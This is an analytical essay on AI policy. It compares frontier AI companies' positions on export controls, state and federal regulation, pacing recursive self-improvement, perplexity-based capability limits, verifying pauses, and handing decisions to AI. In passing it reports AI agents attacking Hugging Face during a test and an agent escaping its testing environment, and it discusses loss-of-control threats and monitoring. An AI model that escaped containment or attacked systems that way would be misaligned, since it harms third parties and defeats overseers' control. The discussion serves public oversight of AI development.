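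The case for export controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, denying China the best chips for two or three years could cover the whole period that Anthropic considers decisive. If it arrives in 2045, China has twenty years to build its own chip industry while American companies lose foreign customers. Google's objection to strict rules is therefore much stronger on a long timeline. A company that expects AGI soon and still wants looser controls has to argue that foreign customers matter more than a temporary lead, or that the controls don't work.

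Anthropic's energy request depends on a different forecast, that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027. Developers could need that much power even if powerful AI were decades away, as long as bigger training runs remained worthwhile. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts in the United States alone, more than the worldwide growth of nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026 in a projection that Google cited. OpenAI (2025) later asked for even more, urging the United States in October 2025 to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

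Better government testing and better statistics on jobs are worth having on any timeline, since both take years to set up and cost little if AI falls short of expectations. The value of Lehane's proposed "National Transmission Highway Act" depends heavily on the timeline, since power lines, as he noted, can take ten years or more to complete. Unless the act drastically shortened that time, many of the lines would be finished well after AGI arrived, if Altman was right about when to expect it.

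### What executives were saying in the same months

Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's submission to Trump's officials two months later omitted this forecast but repeated much of Altman's February essay *Three Observations*, including the claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that prices fall tenfold each year. But the essay had warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. In the submission, Lehane instead wrote about the hundreds of thousands of jobs that building AI infrastructure would create or support, and did not mention AI escaping human control.

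Such gaps can have ordinary explanations. The White House had asked for priority actions, not forecasts, and a company letter usually contains only what several departments can agree on. All five companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that sent its own reply on national security and public safety, so each could leave part of that subject to the group. A less charitable reading is that the omissions were deliberate, because an official who expected AGI before the next inauguration might have asked why testing should be voluntary. The letter is consistent with both readings.

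OpenAI's view of licensing has changed. In May 2023 Altman urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. DeepSeek's progress gave him a new reason to worry about delay, since American rules would not bind a Chinese rival. But the models had also become much more capable, which would normally strengthen the case for licensing.

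Anthropic was consistent about dates, as one would expect of a company that wanted the government to hurry. It said less about harm. Two months before Amodei warned of mass unemployment, Anthropic had asked for new questions in government surveys and a study of how AI might change the tax base. Surveys are a reasonable first step when nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, but they are also easy to request from an administration that dislikes bad news about AI. On control, Anthropic asked in its submission only for a study of the security that "highly agentic models" might need, though in his April essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* Amodei called humanity's ignorance of how AI works unacceptable.

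Anthropic also said nothing about copyright while authors were suing it over books it had used for training. It may have left copyright out because it had limited its submission to national security and prosperity. It may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to the lawsuit, which it later settled for $1.5 billion, or been content to benefit from anything OpenAI and Google won. Litigation alone doesn't explain the omission, because OpenAI and Google were also defending copyright suits and still raised the issue.

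Google told the White House that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Three weeks later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a plan for preventing AI from causing severe harm. They did not suggest that people had been worrying too much, but the two documents are compatible if Google thinks engineers should handle most of the danger and legislators less of it. That March, Hassabis was saying human-level AI was five to ten years away, so Google had less reason than OpenAI to mention a date.

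Microsoft's essay is the most consistent with its executives' statements. It called AI "the electricity of our age", and in February 2025 Nadella dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He thought economic growth was a better test. *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), Smith's Senate testimony that May, also compared AI to electricity and machine tools. This view suits Microsoft well because it earns its money when ordinary businesses use AI, but its executives at least held the same view in front of every audience.

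Meta moved in the other direction. In a reply to another government consultation, Meta (2024) acknowledged that releasing any AI involves a trade-off between risk and reward, and wrote that it was "not dogmatic" about openness. A year later it told the White House not to restrict open models. Within four months, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta could consistently want the right to publish its models without promising to use it, but officials who accepted its argument that America needed open models to compete with DeepSeek might still have felt misled.

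The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, and said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. It still wanted stricter export controls and a transparency standard for developers.

### European and state rules

The companies' reactions to actual laws are a better guide to what they will accept than their policy requests. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show it another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code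 created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Signing the EU's code of practice was weak evidence that a company approved of it. In March Google had told the White House that disclosure rules like those the EU was considering did harm "while providing little public benefit", and when it signed it said it still feared that European rules would slow AI down. A week before the code came out, Mistral's Mensch had joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. Companies that sign get predictable treatment from the regulator, which matters if they sell to European businesses. Meta refused to sign, although the Commission had warned that it might ask non-signers for more information. Meta still has to obey the act, so the dispute was about how to comply.

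In the United States, the first big test of the companies' positions on regulation was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and let them be sued if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and, after it was amended, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. He later said he had mixed feelings about the bill, which California's governor vetoed.

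SB 53, the law that followed a year later, mostly requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a testing agreement with the federal government, a weaker form of Lehane's bargain. Meta set up a political fund in California to support candidates who favoured light regulation, but called SB 53 a positive step after it passed. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked Congress for a national standard. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass SB 315, an Illinois transparency law, in early 2026.

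These laws require little new work from Anthropic, since it already published most of what they require. They also oblige its competitors to publish the same kinds of information, so supporting them was good for Anthropic's business as well as for safety. The companies generally accept transparency requirements, but they may not accept laws that could stop them from releasing a model.

Anthropic and most of its rivals disagreed more clearly over whether states should be able to regulate AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, arguing that AI would change too fast for such a long ban and that Congress had no national standard to replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

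### From voluntary tests to binding rules

By 2026 the companies were accepting more testing than they had asked for a year earlier. The US government kept the AI Safety Institute, as Anthropic had wanted, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute and called rigorous testing essential to building trust. Such agreements let officials examine a model early but do not give them the power to block its release.

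Amodei asked for that power a month later. The legislative proposal that accompanied *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have outside evaluators test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of those dangers. That limit may be the most important detail in the proposal. Without it, a president could hold up a company's product because its chief executive had criticised him.

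The evaluators could be officials or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Private firms could pay staff more and adapt their tests faster. However, if developers choose and pay their own evaluators, firms will be tempted to win business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To catch this, the government's inspectors would have to be as skilled as the evaluators they inspect.

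Anthropic's requests on work also grew, from surveys to Amodei's proposals for wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. Wage insurance could pay someone who lost a $70,000 job and took one at $50,000 the $20,000 difference while they learned the new trade. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a universal basic income, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. Anthropic would presumably be one of those companies, so self-interest can't easily explain this proposal, though the company risks little by supporting a tax that may never be imposed.

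Amodei also asked for limits on the government itself. In March 2025 Anthropic had wanted the Defense Department to use its full authority to buy AI faster. By June 2026 Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' data from brokers for mass analysis. Both positions fit a company that wants to sell to the military but fears what a government could do with powerful AI.

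OpenAI made a similar shift. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Eighteen months earlier, Lehane had described government partnerships as optional. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 6 September Pachocki argued that voluntary safety policies should become binding. The attack gave OpenAI good reason to change its mind, and also a reason to want to help write rules that were probably coming anyway.

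On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their companies are to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft, which has its own draft code, was not among the six companies.

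An outside auditor could still be useful. One who reported to the board might have noticed that the warnings at OpenAI in May 2026 did not reach the people who needed them. But auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures, not whether the procedures are good enough, so a company with a weak safety policy could pass every audit. The accord also asks for much less than Anthropic and OpenAI had said they wanted a few weeks earlier, so their signatures don't show that they consider it sufficient. A company that opposed binding rules could even use the accord to argue that Congress need not act.

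### What still divides them

The debate over preemption is now about what a national law would contain. Congress could set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law required annual audits, California could require them every three months under a floor but not under a ceiling. Google asked in 2025 for a ceiling on frontier model regulation, while a call for "national" rules is compatible with either. One set of rules would save every developer money, and there is a reasonable case against making a company satisfy fifty legislatures. The danger is that Congress overrides the states first and then writes weak rules or none.

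Google argued in 2025 that whoever has the most control over a step in developing or using AI should be liable for that step. This works well in many cases, such as when a hospital uses a general chatbot to set drug doses against the developer's advice and should answer for the result. But Google also said that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or users, which doesn't follow from the first principle. If a model readily explains how to make a pathogen, its developer had the most control over whether it would. Google would benefit greatly from the broader exemption because it sells models to a vast number of people it can't supervise.

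The companies disagree less about licensing than they used to, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards binding rules. Google opposed most regulatory checkpoints on model development in its 2025 submission. Critics often say that large developers want licences to keep small ones out, and the cost of testing does weigh more on a small company. If testing a model cost $5 million, that would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026. But Amodei's threshold based on computing power would exempt most start-ups, at least until they tried to compete at the frontier.

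The rules Amodei wants would be hardest on developers that publish their weights. He would let the government reverse a release as well as block one. Nobody can reverse an open release, so regulators would have to be certain before allowing one, which they need not be with a closed model. Export controls on weights raise the same difficulty, because publishing weights online exports them to everyone. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights and competes with free models, so it has a commercial reason to favour such controls. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which have built their businesses partly on free models, have the opposite interest.

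Commercial interests affect requests about foreign countries too. Lehane wanted countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" to have the easiest access to American chips. Two months later OpenAI announced a huge data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that bans political parties. Anthropic had warned in its submission that authoritarian regimes were courting American developers with cheap energy. That July *Wired* published a message from Amodei telling staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states after all, and conceding that doing so would probably enrich dictators. As he argued, taking a government's money is less risky than putting a model's weights within its reach. But both companies had asked Washington to treat the politics of AI's foreign partners as a national security matter, and both made an exception when they needed capital.

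## Whether to slow down, and who should stay in control

By autumn 2026, several frontier developers were asking governments to help them slow down. Their chief executives broadly agreed that AI's abilities were growing faster than people's ability to control them. They disagreed about what to limit, and in November they also began to argue publicly about how much authority people should give AI.

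### The agreement of September

The employees who signed July's open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). They left open when to use these tools to slow down, so both people who thought AI was still fairly safe and people who wanted to cancel the next training run could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

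Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that the letter makes sense only if companies are close to fully automating AI research and doing so would be dangerous. They are unsure whether either is true, so they recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. His three-step plan starts with placing evaluators inside every company, which he compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express). A company can take this step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

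The next step, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, is harder. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", probably because antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back better products. He therefore wanted government support, but because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards.

Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. None of them said how much slower AI should advance, so they could still disagree about whether to delay a model by a week or by two years.

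### Who objected, and why

In mid-September, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Letting each company judge its own models works fairly well when a bad release mostly hurts that company and its customers, but it works badly for self-improvement, because a company that waits bears all of the disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. Zuckerberg later proposed restricting the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement, which is itself a kind of shared limit.

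Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already criticized Amodei in June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. Huang argued that developers who want safe AI should work in the open. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it doesn't give anyone more time to fix them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells chips to most of the companies that would be slowing down.

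Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Supporters of this position usually argue that limiting American companies would help China catch up.

China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks with the United States. But Amodei wants China to cooperate while the United States tightens its controls on chip exports, which the Chinese government has long condemned. In November he backed three bills to tighten the controls, according to Mowshowitz. From China's point of view, he is asking it to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place.

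Amodei hopes that a slowdown could provide an extra year or two for safety work. But he also says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay. A slowdown that long would use up the American lead unless chip controls also slowed China down. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports an even smaller gap from Epoch AI, which estimates that the best freely downloadable models, many of which are Chinese, are only about four months behind closed ones.

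In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that Amodei is asking for too little. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development in the United States as soon as possible, partly to convince China that Americans were serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

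His plan could use up much of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. Amodei's plan avoids this, but it can make the risks very small only if researchers can learn to align much more capable systems within a year or two. Hubinger, who leads that work at Anthropic, says the company isn't clearly on course to find a plan for superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt that a year or two is enough.

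### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei published his second essay on pacing on the same day that Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei wanted five principles in federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and pacing in general. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the industry: limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each new capability threshold.

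| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | How soon a new model may help build the next one | How far AI may surpass people |
| First number | 60 to 90 days | None |
| What a company must show | Risk assessments and outside test results | Adequate safeguards, at first mainly that people can monitor the model |
| Who enforces it | Government, with evaluators it licenses | Not named |
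| Form | Federal law, which states could mostly exceed | Shared standards |

In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. Now he also wanted it to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters, since the agents did their damage during a test. He also argued that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which is almost the opposite of the bargain Lehane had offered the White House in 2025.

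The waiting period is Amodei's most original idea. Suppose a company needs 120 days to turn one model into the next, and does nothing during a 90-day wait. The wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days, so progress is a little over half as fast. If AI later does the same work in ten days, the wait lengthens the cycle to 100 days, so progress is a tenth as fast. The rule therefore slows a runaway loop of AI building better AI much more than it slows ordinary research, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

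In practice it would slow both by less than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The rule would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide one large improvement into several small ones. Even if every improvement triggered the wait, Lifland's median estimate was that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, roughly one waiting period, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and the results depend on his forecast of how fast AI would otherwise improve. He supports the rule but wants a longer wait.

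According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. As stated, the complaint is unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But he would also let an agency extend the wait "substantially", and a president who disliked a company could put pressure on that agency. The law would need to specify what evidence justifies an extension.

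OpenAI's Altman and Brockman would restrict even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If an AI recommended a financial strategy that no director of a bank could follow, the directors couldn't tell whether it was sound, even if the AI was honest and the strategy excellent. Their power to refuse it would therefore give them little control. Amodei's waiting period would not prevent this, because AI could eventually become just as incomprehensible in 90-day steps. But OpenAI's limits would not by themselves stop a company from racing from one threshold to the next, so the two proposals would work better together.

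Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI was more specific three years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability could grow each year and proposed an international inspector like the one for nuclear energy. Altman did say in November that "the details will matter a lot", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). There is also a good reason for one company not to choose the limit alone, since it could set it just beyond its own best model.

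### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability q, its loss on that token is −ln(q), which is small when q is close to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

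perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, which means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.72 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.9 gives a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.46.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own results in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gave log-perplexity, which is just the average loss, and the table converts it.

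| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Far greater skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI gave open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking proofs |
| Range that Pachocki expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

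These figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later training that turns them into products. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come from base models. He warns that AI could make a series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as suddenly as it did in mathematics. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring.

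Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure legislators have used to define frontier models. As training methods improve, a company can train a better model with the same number of chips, so a limit on computing power gets weaker every year. A limit on perplexity would cover gains from better methods as well as from bigger computers. It also works no matter how much of the research AI does.

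It is much less useful for comparing companies. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, and a company that trained on more code would tend to do better on such a test without being more capable in general. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give "unverifiable" a one-in-eight chance of being the next word. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 2.08 and its perplexity on that word is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, its average loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it seems much better even though both models made the same prediction.

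In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte instead. This divides the total loss by the length of the text, so both models would score 0.25 on the twelve letters of "unverifiable". Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is fair because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI gave it permission to publish results on the test data. Other companies would need a shared test that nobody had trained on.

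Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from longer reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can solve far harder problems, but its base model predicts text no better than before. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including useful agents. This is the measure's most serious weakness, and it is why OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests.

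Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. For example, a model that always favours the right token, but with only 51% confidence, has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right token 99% nine times out of ten, but on the tenth gives it 40% and prefers a wrong one, has a lower perplexity of 1.11 despite making more mistakes. This flaw matters less for spotting dangerous models, because confidence and accuracy have usually improved together from one generation to the next.

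Pachocki also admits that loss can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, he expects small improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence. Equally spaced limits would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability, so developers would have to put the limits closer together without knowing by how much.

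OpenAI could still learn a lot from tracking its own models this way, and regulators could use a sudden drop as a reason to test a model more thoroughly. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. He thinks Anthropic may have to wait until mid-December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends.

### What the companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. These positions are consistent, since both assume that one company slowing down by itself achieves little, but the February change removed the one promise that could have made Anthropic fall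 behind its competitors.

Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the company explained its call as mainly concerning future models that could fully automate AI research. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the essay sound more urgent than Anthropic's conduct, and a reader could easily have thought Amodei meant the current pace.

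Anthropic's prospectus states more bluntly that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line quoted by Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads the document as making RSI the core of the business plan, with Anthropic pacing itself only if its rivals do too. Anthropic is under financial pressure to keep releasing models, because models less than six months old produced over 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak.

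By the end of November, though, Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could be extended. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Because new models quickly affect Anthropic's revenue, the pause in releases could easily cost it more than the training delay.

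Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which a new frontier model may do safety research but may not help improve future models. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, could hardly believe how short this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, so the waiting periods would give people 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

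Häggström is right that the wait is small, and Lifland's model gives a similar impression. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later run can start with better methods.

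Stopping alone might also achieve less than Häggström hopes. If Anthropic stopped, Google or OpenAI would probably still build the dangerous system, though somewhat later. But Amodei admits that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, so the delay would have some value, and a leading company's decision to stop might alarm governments enough to act. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended the case for stopping alone against the writer Scott Alexander.

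OpenAI has paused more often, though mostly in response to failures. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent escaped a testing environment, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on security, "at a real competitive cost". It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product it had planned to release in October, and that decision is better evidence of caution than an essay would be.

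But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and the chart it published in November extends to GPT-6.2 and a better internal model. Either its September pause was fairly short or it had already done much of the pretraining. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although Hassabis had supported pacing.

Slower progress also makes AI safer only if researchers can use the extra time. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. One week may not be typical, and some safety work needs little computing power. Still, doubling that share would help in the same way as doubling the time, and Anthropic could do it without anyone else's agreement.

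### Whether anyone can verify a pause

When an interviewer asked Altman on 18 November whether Anthropic was developing AI safely, he said he didn't know, and added, "I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap. If rivals with hundreds of experts can't tell, the public can't either. Outsiders can't see why a model hasn't been released, so a company that was waiting for chips or fixing a bug could describe the delay as caution and nobody outside could prove otherwise. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but the public mostly has to rely on what they say.

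Verification matters because it determines how much a company can gain by cheating. Suppose developers agree to a three-month pause and one secretly keeps training. It gains two weeks if the others find out after two weeks, but three months, about the usual gap between leading American companies, if they find out only when the new model appears. A company that fears a competitor will do this will be tempted to cheat first.

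Embedded evaluators could make cheating much harder. They could inspect records of what each chip cluster was doing and check whether researchers had access to a new model during its waiting period. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI announced in November that it was bringing in teams from METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI. Evaluators can still disclose only what the company allows, unless the law provides otherwise, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's strongest evidence. For a pause, though, rivals and regulators mostly need a yes-or-no answer on whether a company is complying, which the company can publish without revealing its methods.

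Checking on another country would be much harder. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that inspectors could track computing power and energy use, which might well reveal a huge training run but would not show whether a Chinese company had waited 14 days or 90 before letting its new model help with research. An international agreement would therefore have to begin with limits on large training runs, even if a waiting period would address RSI more directly.

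The criticism is fair when applied to the pauses so far, which are therefore weak evidence of anyone's restraint. It is a weaker objection to pacing in general, because the companies have proposed a way to check one another and have begun to try it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Even if developers agreed on a pace, they would still have to decide how much people should let AI do once it is much more capable than they are. Altman had warned since August that people could lose control of AI, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* interpreted his remarks as aimed at Amodei. In November he said that a cure for cancer is a terrible sales pitch if it means "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future". On 22 November Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though neither he nor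 Altman named Anthropic.

Three days later, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) connected these attacks to a view she described as common inside the company. Unnamed sources told her that some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. She also mentioned an old slide that emerged in a lawsuit and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

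The best argument for handing some decisions over to AI is that doing so could save lives. If self-driving cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do, requiring a human driver means more deaths. The same could be true of refusing help from an AI that diagnoses illness or prevents accidents at a power station. Such a refusal would be hard to defend, and people who hold this view think it could be unethical.

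Mills quoted several of Amodei's earlier statements. In February he said that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, though society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would one day lead research projects and give orders to people. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for, though he said human values could guide it. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

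Amodei answered the same day in a long post, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He wrote, "I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will' to AI systems", and called it absurd to suggest that he did. He added that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to the article, he did not address his earlier remarks.

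Dario Amodei's main argument was that his critics had confused doing tasks with governing people. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he would let AI drive vehicles, design drugs and write entire programs, but leave political decisions to democratic processes. He said people have often defended autocracy as faster and more efficient, but that this wouldn't justify autocracy even if it were true. He also accepted limits on some tasks, saying that companies might have to delay some kinds of automation to give workers time to adapt, and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself.

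The distinction rebuts the most serious version of the charge, because letting AI steer a car has little to do with free will, and "life-critical" decisions of that kind are mostly technical. It also explains how the February remark can be compatible with his reply.

The distinction breaks down when a task gives whoever does it power over other people. If a government uses AI to decide who qualifies for disability payments, the AI is doing the task of processing forms, but it is also governing, because its decisions can determine whether someone can pay the rent. Voters might set the rules and still have no practical control if nobody in the office remembers how to apply them without AI. An economy in which AI systems decide whom to reward, like the one in his 2024 essay, would cross his own line unless people could change or overrule those decisions.

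Amodei also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same automation as everyone else. He has a point, since OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and Meta wants a personal superintelligence to advise people all day. Either system could take decisions away from people without anyone intending it. But OpenAI has at least proposed to stop AI from getting too far ahead of human understanding, which Amodei has not, and the proposal would affect its own products if it ever became a rule.

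The rival executives differ less about today's products than their language suggests. They all sell agents that act for people, and they all say people should stay in charge. Their harder disagreement is about a future AI that is aligned, reliable and far beyond human understanding. Altman thinks people shouldn't build it until they can keep up with it. Amodei would let it do a lot of work under democratic authority, but he hasn't explained how voters or officials could judge work they could no longer follow.
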